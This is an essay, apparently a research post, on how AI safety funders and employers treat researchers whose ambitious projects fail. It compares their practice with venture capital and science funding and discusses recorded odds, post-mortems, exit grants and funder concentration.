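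Another of Manifund's successes, Neuronpedia, also began as an idea for a game. It received $2,500 in 2023, then moved away from the game and built open-source tools for examining neural networks. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use these tools, and the project's later funders include the LTFF. A funder that had checked only whether the game was released would have recorded a failure.

### What the largest funders check

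People whose projects disappoint can apply to few large funders. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's donations to AI safety at $400 million in 2025, compared with $60 million from Longview Philanthropy and $30 million from Macroscopic. The gap may narrow in 2026, because Longview expects to give $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation $250 million. Until then, one organisation's opinion of a failed project could matter a lot. That is bad for people it misjudges but may help those whose work it knows well, just as founders did better when a previous investor backed them again.

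In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) describes larger grants and faster decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the one who investigated it. When the staff believe in a team, they want to fund it generously, and they encourage their strongest grantees to ask for more. This makes it easier to get money for an ambitious project, but the announcement does not cover what happens when such a project fails, so a grantee has to guess whether the staff would still believe in the team.

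Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs, not on good results. Resolution intends either to make progress towards alignment methods that people can trust or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. Because it stated the second aim in advance, it could fairly present a well-supported negative result as part of what it set out to do.

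The UK's AISI offered stricter terms in its Alignment Project, which gave grants of £50,000 to £1 million. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required proposals to go beyond small improvements to existing work and to show a realistic way of achieving their goals on time and within budget. These requirements conflict when the most original idea is also the least likely to work. AISI normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. At the end, its staff check whether the project has met all the agreed outcomes.

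Whether these rules punish failed research bets depends on how the milestones are written. A team that promises to test a deception-detection method on three AI models, rather than to produce a reliable detector, can deliver even if the method doesn't work. UK AISI assigns each shortlisted applicant an expert who helps improve the proposal, which gives them a chance to choose milestones of this kind. UK AISI does not say in the guidance whether a negative result would count against a later application.

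Success doesn't guarantee more money either. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. In Manso's model, people explore when they know that lasting success will bring a reward later. A single grant with no prospect of renewal gives them less reason to explore. *Request for Proposals*, another funder's call for work on AI governance, offers possible renewal after one or two years, "based on project success". But if success means good results, this is the strict early review that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute avoids.

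Some people in the field would prefer clearer rules, even if they were stricter. Someone who had run an AI policy group complained publicly that funders had never explained what they thought it should achieve with $2 million. The proposed remedy was written scoring like that used in American homelessness programmes, with points for specific results and a written explanation for any exception. This would make it harder for funders to turn against a group for reasons they could not defend. But it would also encourage applicants to choose work that reliably earns points, and in the lemonade-stand experiment, paying people for results from the start made them explore least.

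### Research teams that gave up an agenda

Alignment researchers with a permanent employer can have a project fail without having to apply for new funding or another job. Three organisations have publicly moved away from ambitious agendas, for different reasons.

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, began looking for new foundations for AI that would make systems easier to understand and align. It kept most of this research private. At the end of 2020 it announced that progress had been too slow and that its leaders would look for more promising approaches. The secrecy may have hurt the job prospects of anyone who left, because outside employers could see that the programme had fallen short but had no way to judge the person's work.

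Google DeepMind's interpretability team hoped sparse autoencoders would reveal the concepts a network uses. When the team tested them on a practical task, detecting harmful requests, a much simpler method did better. The team published that negative result in 2025 and went on to study models in other ways.

Anthropic's interpretability team had been trying to explain in full how neural networks work. In a 2026 update on the team's priorities, Jack Lindsey, one of its members, wrote that this had proved difficult and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could pay off sooner. The team was making more progress with methods for translating a network's internal activity into text. Anthropic already used such tools to help monitor its models, so work towards the original goal had produced something useful.

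As Gromb and Scharfstein's model predicts for established companies, DeepMind and Anthropic reassigned people whose abilities they already knew. The researchers didn't have to convince someone who didn't know them that the method was at fault. They could also publish a negative result without risking next year's salary, which could help other researchers avoid the same failed approach. An independent researcher who publishes the same result may give the next funder a reason to reject them.

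But these teams may not be typical. Their members have skills that AI companies badly want, and an employer is more likely to announce a change of direction when it has other work for them. Researchers who left quietly after a disappointing project do not appear in such announcements. Redeployment also has a drawback, which is that the employer chooses the next project. A researcher who still believed neural networks could be fully explained might have to pursue that goal somewhere else.

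### Independent researchers

An independent researcher's income stops when their grant runs out, and the next funder may know little about the work and have little time to study it. According to a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires some of its grantmakers temporarily, and they distribute millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. That may be long enough to recognise a good organisation, but working out why a single obscure theoretical project failed could take just as long.

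Personal contacts can make up for this. In 2023, Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, was about to spend his time applying for jobs when Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor, paid $7,200 for five weeks of his research instead. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Timaeus's first funding came mainly from Evan Hubinger, who had mentored its founder. Both funders acted on what they already knew about the person, as an employer does when it redeploys someone. A researcher without such contacts has to rely on published results, which a failed project lacks.

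Joseph Bloom's career suggests that people can do well even when enthusiasm for their method fades. Bloom had worked independently for six months when he received $25,000 from Manifund's regrantors to fund another six. He used the money to release a software library for training and studying sparse autoencoders, and worked with DeepMind on a large public collection of them. DeepMind later gave the method a lower priority, but Bloom now leads AISI's work on model transparency. Employers could judge his ability from the software, whatever the method's prospects. Researchers whose failed projects leave only notes and abandoned proofs have less to show an employer.

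These examples all come from a list of Manifund's best grants, so they show that independent researchers can find a way forward but not how often they do. The critic of the video game grant also found independent researchers who had published no papers from their proposed work. Nobody has reported what became of them, and some may have found good jobs.

### Do people in AI safety look down on founders?

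In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd argues that researchers and prolific writers have higher status, better pay and better access to advisers than people who start organisations. He adds that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately held back the growth of new organisations, so founders cannot count on their support. If he is right, people who start organisations in AI safety also face a penalty for doing so.

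Kidd is a founder and acknowledges the conflict of interest, and he describes many of his claims as poorly substantiated. His claims have also become somewhat less true since he made them. He wanted funders to invite proposals for new organisations, and Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is now looking for people to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives.

A critic replied that the best organisations in the field came from people who had written a lot and developed their own understanding of the problem. The critic argued that encouraging many young people to found organisations would mostly produce companies that sell training material to AI developers. The critic also doubted that funders could filter out weak applicants, because people who feel entitled to a field's money and status pressure it to lower its standards, and some learn to imitate whatever the selectors look for.

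Kidd answered with figures from MATS, which he helps to run. It accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025, and he reported that measures of participants' technical ability, including their mentors' ratings, had risen. The critic was unconvinced, because the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were trying to game the selection. Many mentors now mainly want good machine learning researchers, whereas the critic cared about understanding the risks from AI. Kidd largely agreed about the mentors but considered their preference an advantage.

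Their disagreement affects failed founders too. If Kidd is right about selection, funders can give many people a chance and forgive those who fail, because most of them were capable. If the critic is right, each failed founder is more likely to be someone who should not have been funded, as happens in the model by Lukyanov and colleagues when the bar for trying falls.

### Leaving a career to try

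Many people risk their savings and careers on AI safety work before any funder risks money on them. A model that circulated in the field shows why it can make sense to leave a good job to look for such work, even if the attempt will probably fail.

In an invented example, a software engineer takes six months off to look for a job in AI safety, at a cost of £40,000. She values such a job, including the good she would do in it, at £200,000 more than her present career. The attempt is worth making if her chance of success is above 20%, so people who choose sensibly could still fail almost four times out of five.

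Her attempt may still be bad for the field. If 100 people already want ten jobs, she has about a 10% chance of getting one, and if she does, she takes it from someone else. If her work would be worth £20,000 more than that person's, her attempt adds £2,000 on average. If she used to give to charity and stops while she is looking, the lost donations could easily be worth more. But if a few people are so much better than the rest that the average difference is £200,000, her attempt adds £20,000. Encouraging many people to try makes sense only if researchers differ enormously in how much they achieve, and nobody has published the data needed to find out whether they do.

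The model concerns people competing for existing jobs, so it applies less well to founders, who may create jobs for others. It also assumes that the outcome of each application is independent of the rest. In practice, someone rejected by one employer is more likely to be rejected by the next, so the engineer's real odds are worse than one would expect from the number of applications.

The cost of failing may also last longer than six months. Belgian business owners who returned to employment were still earning about 11% less for the same work five years later, after allowing for their apparent preference for flexibility. If failing cost the engineer 11% of an £80,000 salary for five years, she would need a 34% chance of success instead of 20%. A six-month break would probably do less damage than years of running a business. Still, advisers who encourage such moves should know how old employers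 receive people who fail, and no one has measured that yet.

### The argument over celebrating failure

Dan Braun wrote a tribute on LessWrong to researchers whose ambitious projects had not worked out. It is part of a longer debate about failure in the effective altruism movement, many of whose members fund or work on AI safety. The usual example of a good failure in that debate is No Lean Season, a scheme that helped poor people in Bangladesh travel to find seasonal work. The charity behind it won praise for closing the scheme after deciding that it was no longer effective.

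A former startup founder objected that celebration is not enough. At the events where entrepreneurs describe their failures, the speakers had usually gone on to succeed. Nobody celebrated a third failed company, or the breakdown and years of money trouble that came with it. People who fail need advice, an explanation when a funder rejects them, and support while they find their next job. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, gives career guidance to participants who don't found one, introduces them to other employers and sometimes extends their stipend. Like the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's two years of tapering funding, this help makes failing less damaging without requiring anyone to pretend that the project went well.

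Others saw dangers in too much support. If money is easy to get, a mediocre project can continue for years when its staff would do more good elsewhere. Detailed feedback also takes time, which funders are short of. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, so explaining rejections leaves it less time for other applications.

The debate also produced a warning that even a small claimed chance of success may be a wild exaggeration if success means saving humanity from extinction. Claiming a 5% chance of an enormous result can help a researcher get funded and later excuse a failure, because failing at a long shot is weak evidence about ability. A funder could tell whether such estimates were honest only by comparing many of them with what happened, which would require the kind of review that the LTFF's critics were asking for.

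## What carries over from startups to alignment research

Employers treat some failed founders much better than others. Americans who had raised venture capital mostly moved into more senior jobs after their startups failed, while Belgian business owners who returned to employment earned less for years. How much of this applies to alignment researchers depends on which group they resemble.

| | Venture-backed startup | Ordinary self-employment | Alignment research |
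|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the attempt? | Professional investors | Customers, and later recruiters | Grantmakers and senior researchers |
| Can people see success? | Yes, usually within ten years | The owner can, but an employer seldom can | People may disagree for years |
| Does anyone know the odds at the start? | Yes for startups in general, but hardly for a single company | Roughly, from how long most businesses last | Seldom, unless the researcher states them |
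| How many funders or employers are there? | Many | Many | A few large funders and a small job market |
| Who gains from a hit? | Founders and investors | The owner | Mostly the public |
| Who loses from a bad attempt? | Mainly investors and staff | Mainly the owner and lenders | Possibly the public |

Alignment research looks most like venture capital at the start of a project, because funders choose among many applicants and expect most projects to disappoint. Winning a competitive grant can also reassure a later employer, as venture funding may have done for the American founders.

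An independent researcher who lives on small grants is more like the Belgian business owners. Employers may know only that the project ended, and may wonder whether the researcher's other skills have faded.

Alignment research differs from startups in who profits from success. Founders and their investors both make money when a startup succeeds, but a researcher who solves an important alignment problem may earn little more than one who doesn't, and the funder earns nothing. Even when Coefficient Giving invests in a for-profit AI company, by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. This keeps its policy work independent of how well the company does.

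A venture firm that wrongly avoids failed founders leaves good companies to its competitors, and its returns eventually suffer. An alignment funder may never discover the same mistake, because it has no profits to lose. Competition won't push alignment funders to adopt good practices, so they need to do so deliberately.

### Recording the odds and when to stop

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter specific genes in mammalian cells, because they thought the new DNA had almost no chance of pairing with the matching sequence in the genome. Azoulay and colleagues recount that Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third project anyway. It worked, the NIH renewed his grant in 1984, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2007.

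Capecchi later wrote that his NIH funding would have stopped abruptly if he hadn't got strong results in time. The next funder could then have learned from the reviewers' comments that experts had thought the odds were tiny at the start, which would have made the failure weak evidence about his skill. The comments would also have shown that he had ignored advice, which might have been some evidence about his judgement.

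Capecchi's reviewers were too pessimistic, and early estimates will often be wrong. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) argue in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* that investors can rarely know a new technology's potential without funding it in stages and learning from each one. An alignment funder could do the same by recording an estimate at the start, revising it at each stage, and agreeing in advance which results would end the project. "Stop if the method explains no more than random guessing after a year" is a better condition than "stop if the reviewers lose confidence", because the second would have ended Capecchi's work before it began.

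Funders need to be able to stop funding a project, because promising to continue is expensive. Suppose a project needs £100,000 for a first test and another £1 million to finish. A funder who has promised to continue will spend £1.1 million. One who can stop after a bad result will spend £200,000 on average if the test has a 10% chance of going well, and £800,000 if it has a 70% chance. The promise therefore adds an average of £900,000 to the cost of the riskier project, but only £300,000 to the cost of the safer one.

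Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) find in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* that tolerating early failure leads investors to choose less radical projects. In *Innovation Policies*, they make the same argument and conclude that only investors who have not committed to tolerating early failure can start the most radical projects.

This can be compatible with Manso's case for tolerating early failure, because a funder can stop a project and still support the person. X, the research lab of Google's parent company Alphabet, tries to do this. When a team ends its own project, the head of the lab brings its members on stage and tells the audience that they did more for innovation that quarter than anyone else there. The team members receive bonuses, take a holiday, and then start or join another project.

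Teller (2016) says in *Celebrating Failure as Success* that when a boss tells people to fail fast, they will first wonder whether they will lose their job, their staff or their bonus. In a later interview with DLD, he described a team that spent hours explaining to him why X should close its project. Teller runs X, so his stories are better evidence of what the lab intends than of how well it works.

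A bonus for stopping could tempt people to give up too early, or to start something just to end it. X's managers can guard against this because they see their staff at work, but a funder who reads two reports a year can't. A funder could make a more modest offer, letting researchers who stop early keep part of their remaining pay. Suppose a researcher on a one-year grant that pays £5,000 a month realises after six months that the idea is hopeless. She has a strong reason to carry on if stopping means losing the remaining £30,000. Letting her keep three months' pay while she looks for other work would weaken that reason and still save the funder £15,000.

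Applicants can also manipulate the odds they report, even if they report them before the grant, because claiming a small chance of an enormous result can win the money and excuse a failure. The grantmaker should therefore write down its own estimate.

Checking estimates of a project's chance of success takes many grants. If 20 projects each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 12%, so 20 failures don't prove that anyone exaggerated. With 100 such projects, the chance of two or fewer successes would be only about 1 in 500.

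### What a good post-mortem is worth

A funder can use recorded odds to judge how much to infer from a failure, and a post-mortem can provide new evidence about the researcher. In the earlier long-shot example, 175 of 200 people failed, including 80 able people. Suppose, again for illustration, that able people write a strong post-mortem 70% of the time and the others 30% of the time. Then 56 able people and 28 or 29 others would write a strong one.

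| What the funder knows | Chance of being able | Chance that the next long shot succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Has never tried | 50% | 12.5% |
| Failed, nothing else known | 46% | 12% |
| Failed and wrote a strong post-mortem | 66% | 15% |
| Failed and wrote a weak post-mortem | 27% | 9% |
| Succeeded | 80% | 17% |

A researcher who failed is a better bet than a newcomer if they wrote a strong post-mortem and a worse bet if the post-mortem was weak, so a funder that treats all failures alike will misjudge both kinds of researcher.

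If a second grant costs £200,000 and a success is worth £1.6 million to the funder, the grant is worth making only if it has at least a 12.5% chance of success. Without post-mortems, the funder would narrowly turn down everyone who had failed. With them, it would fund the roughly 84 people who wrote strong ones and could expect about £3.3 million more in value than it spent. That gain averages about £19,000 for each of the 175 people, so the post-mortems are worth reading if each costs less than that to read.

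The closest support for writing post-mortems comes from crowdfunding experiments by Zunino and colleagues, in which credible evidence of skill restored investors' willingness to back failed founders. A post-mortem has to provide that kind of evidence, which blaming bad luck does not do. A researcher who explains exactly which assumption was wrong, and how the results show it, demonstrates a skill the next project will need.

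Other researchers can benefit too. X's *Moonshot Compost* reports that an abandoned attempt to make fuel from seawater led to two more clean energy projects and helped inspire Ebb Carbon, a company some of the former team founded to remove carbon from the atmosphere. However, X chose examples where something useful survived, and one of the two energy projects has also closed.

Writing a careful post-mortem may take a researcher several weeks, unpaid unless the grant covers them. Some alignment results are too sensitive to publish because they could help someone build a more dangerous system. In those cases a funder could accept a confidential post-mortem, but it wouldn't help the researcher's reputation elsewhere.

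Once post-mortems affect funding, people will learn to write impressive ones, with help from advisers or AI systems. If less able researchers could produce a strong post-mortem 60% of the time instead of 30%, a strong one would raise the estimated chance that its writer is an able researcher to only 50%. The writer's next long shot would then have a 12.4% chance of success, just too low to justify a second grant even after a strong post-mortem.

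Code, data and notes dated during the project are harder to fake, and so are good answers to unexpected questions. For renewal, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute asks scientists to submit only their five most notable papers and a short research plan, then to defend the work in person before a panel of leading scientists. The whole review takes six weeks, according to Azoulay and colleagues. An alignment funder could ask for a short post-mortem and spend an hour questioning the researcher about it.

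### Time to find the next post

A researcher who has shown ability may still run out of money before anyone notices that ability. Howard Hughes scientists get two years of tapering support in this situation, but the lemonade-stand experiment is cleaner evidence that such payments work. According to the blog Nintil, the reported benefits of Howard Hughes funding may be too good to be true, and a scheme for a narrow elite might not work on a larger scale.

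Alignment funders already pay for some career transitions. Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding* was open to plans that might be unlikely to work out, provided applicants had thought them through. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, handed the programme to the training organisation BlueDot Impact in September 2026. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* offers $20,000 to $200,000 and lists 84 awards worth $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000. But the grants are meant for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity, so someone whose alignment project has just failed would have to present their search for another job as a transition.

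Organisations sometimes get help when a funder leaves. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Research* reproduces the announcement of a $150,000 "exit grant" from Open Philanthropy to support a group working to improve science while it looked for other funders. Open Philanthropy wasn't responding to a failure, as it had moved away from the subject and did not feel able to evaluate the group's work. But the same arrangement would suit a researcher whose project has ended.

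This support leaves less money for new projects. Suppose a funder has $10 million, each grant costs $100,000, and one in eight succeeds. It can make 100 grants and expect 12 or 13 successes. If it pays $20,000 to everyone who fails, it can afford only about 85 grants. To get as many successes as before, it would need a success rate of 14.6% instead of 12.5%. To raise the rate that much, the payments would have to attract better applicants, encourage better projects or keep able people in the field for another attempt.

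People could also treat the payment as a paid holiday. The French insurance for unemployed founders reduced benefits as earnings rose, which Hombert and colleagues think made it hard to abuse unless people hid their income. An alignment funder could similarly end the payments when the researcher finds work. It could also set them below the original grant and require a post-mortem before the first payment.

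### A job to go back to

Researchers who already have a job may need only a promise that they can return to it. Canada's longer parental leave, which came with such a promise, increased the number of mothers who started businesses. Gottlieb and colleagues also mention that the four business students who founded the glasses company Warby Parker had all accepted jobs for after graduation in case the company didn't look promising. Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that technology companies could offer long leave with a guaranteed return, though they warn that it would be expensive and do not try to calculate whether the benefits would be worth it.

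An AI company with hundreds of researchers could probably hold a researcher's job open for a year. A nonprofit with eight staff would struggle, because it would have to leave the work undone or hire someone it might not be able to keep. A funder could share that risk by paying for the replacement. But holding jobs open wouldn't help independent researchers, who have no employer to return to.

Staff could use the leave to look for a better job, and employers could keep the promise on paper while giving the returning researcher worse work. A written agreement about the level of the post would help prevent the second problem. Unlike the Canadian mothers, a researcher who plans to return to an AI company has a reason not to publish anything that would embarrass it. For projects that test whether a company's own safety methods work, a university or another independent employer should therefore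 provide the guarantee.

Investors sometimes hire the founders of failed startups they funded, without having promised them anything. *Transferable Skills?* (Gompers and Mukharlyamov, 2022) studied founders of American venture-backed startups who later became venture capitalists. Of those whose startups had not succeeded, 85% joined a firm that had invested in their startup and so had seen them at work. But only about one in 80 unsuccessful founders became a venture capitalist, so few can rely on this route.

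### Should reviewers have taken such risks themselves?

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, hiring managers who had seriously considered starting a company penalized former founders little or not at all. That is a reason for grant panels to include people who have attempted ambitious research. They know how often a sensible experiment produces nothing, and may more easily tell an honest failure from a badly run project.

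That doesn't mean they will pick better projects. Gompers and Mukharlyamov compared venture capitalists by background and counted an investment as a success if the company went public or sold for more than the total invested in it.

| Venture capitalist's background | Investments that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Founded a startup that succeeded | 29.8% |
| Never founded a venture-backed startup | 23.2% |
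| Founded a startup that did not succeed | 19.2% |

Former founders who had failed did worst as investors. They also joined investment firms with weaker records than the firms successful founders joined, so they may have seen less promising companies. Gompers and Mukharlyamov attribute the successful founders' advantage largely to the help these investors gave companies after investing, so it is weaker evidence about choosing projects than it first appears. A grant reviewer whose role ends after reading a proposal can't give that help.

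Choosing reviewers by their past hits would be difficult too. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) finds that fewer than 40% of American venture capitalists who have made an investment have ever had a successful one, and that 5% of venture capitalists account for about 90% of profits. Some of this success comes from reputation. Investors who narrowly made the *Forbes* top 100 list went on to do better than those who narrowly missed it, probably because they gained access to better startups. Reputation may be even harder to separate from judgement in alignment, where people seldom agree on what counts as a hit.

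Reviewers who know the applicant may help more than reviewers with a similar past. Hebert and colleagues found that women who had founded a venture-backed company had more trouble than men raising money for another, and that the unequal treatment came mainly from new investors. Investors also became less willing to back women after seeing other women's startups fail, but not more willing after seeing them succeed. An alignment reviewer could make the same mistake by counting one independent researcher's failure against another. A panel could reduce this risk by hearing from someone who has followed the applicant's work closely.

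Alignment has few qualified reviewers, and many of them know each other. Reviewers who expect to need leniency for their own failed research bets may be too lenient with their friends. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute limits such favours by keeping its own investigators off renewal panels. Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that opened in 2026, lists 15 evaluators in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, which gave up its own ambitious programme, and people with very different backgrounds. A mixed panel like this seems safer than one where everyone has failed at similar projects or no one has tried them.

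### Careless bets and poor work

All these practices reduce the consequences of failure, so they could encourage carelessness. In the lemonade-stand experiment, the remedy for careless exploration was to reward eventual success rather than penalize early failure. At the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, results matter much more in the second review than in the first. An alignment funder could likewise be generous after one failed research bet and expect more after several.

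Researchers might also excuse bad work by calling it ambitious. Funders have encouraged this to some extent. Davis (2018) wrote on Open Philanthropy's website that its hits-based approach meant it had much less to gain from holding grantees accountable. That makes sense if accountability means demanding a success from every grant, but funders can still check whether people did the work.

The Bayes example shows why they should. Suppose that among people whose long shots fail, 90% of able people and 60% of the others complete the experiments they had planned. Someone who failed but completed them then has a 56% chance of being able, compared with 50% for a newcomer. The chance falls to 17% for someone who failed without completing them, but that figure should not apply to a researcher who stopped for a reason agreed in advance.

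### Harmful projects and shared mistakes

Venture capital offers little guidance on projects that could make AI more dangerous. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing £10 million of good and a 5% chance of doing £30 million of harm. On average, it does £500,000 more harm than good, not counting its cost, so a funder should turn it down even though success is twice as likely as harm. Rare disasters can outweigh the rest of a portfolio, just as rare hits can, and forgiving the researcher afterwards doesn't prevent the harm.

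The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the larger AI safety funders, has begun asking other organisations for advice on grants whose benefits and harms people dispute. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, nine organisations agreed to review 30 to 35 proposals. They can give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, but cannot veto a grant. Earlier messages had wrongly said the panel could block grants, which shows how easily applicants can mistake advice for a veto.

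For ordinary failures, the danger is that too few people decide what gets funded. Kerr and colleagues warn that a few investors can decide an idea's fate before it can compete in a market. Coefficient Giving expects to give about $1 billion in 2026, more than the other 12 funders in the bulletin's main table combined, although some of that money may go to catastrophic risks other than AI. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, reports attending strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Lewars wants donors to build up several large funders instead of enlarging one, but runs a donor advisory firm and acknowledges the conflict of interest.

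Having more funders helps only if they make up their own minds. Suppose each of five funders has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting a good researcher after a failure. The chance that all five reject her is 1% if they decide independently, but 40% if the other four follow the largest. Several of the smaller funders rely on the same circle of advisers, so the true figure is probably between the two.

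Having more funders also makes it more likely that one will back a harmful project. If each funder has a 5% chance of wrongly approving such a project, the chance that at least one of five will do so is 23%. Lewars calls this a version of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person acts even though everyone else would have refused. Funders should consult each other before backing a project that might do harm, but each should judge a failed researcher without first asking what the others decided.

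Other funders need evidence they can use to make independent judgements. When EA Funds closed the LTFF in August 2026 and replaced it with a new fund under a different head, the LTFF's grantees lost a funder that knew their work. Other funders can still use recorded odds and post-mortems after the organisation that asked for them has closed.

### Researchers have no shares to sell

Founders accept years of risk partly because success could make them rich. Alignment researchers usually have no such prospect. Those who work for AI companies may own shares, but the shares pay off when the company does well, whether or not its alignment research succeeds.

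Prizes for finished work are one possible substitute. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that accept correction from people. Besides its grants, it had paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work by the end of September 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Prizes would have to be much larger to make up for the risk of a long shot. A researcher who gives up £60,000 in pay for a 10% chance of success would need a prize of £600,000 to break even on average, and most people would want more because they dislike risk. The judges would also have to agree that the research had succeeded.

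Paying researchers a proper salary while they work, and for a few months afterwards if they fail, would often cost less than paying them extra to bear the risk. But a salary alone gives them no reason to care whether the project succeeds. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives its scientists a reason without offering shares, because they eventually need important results to keep their funding.
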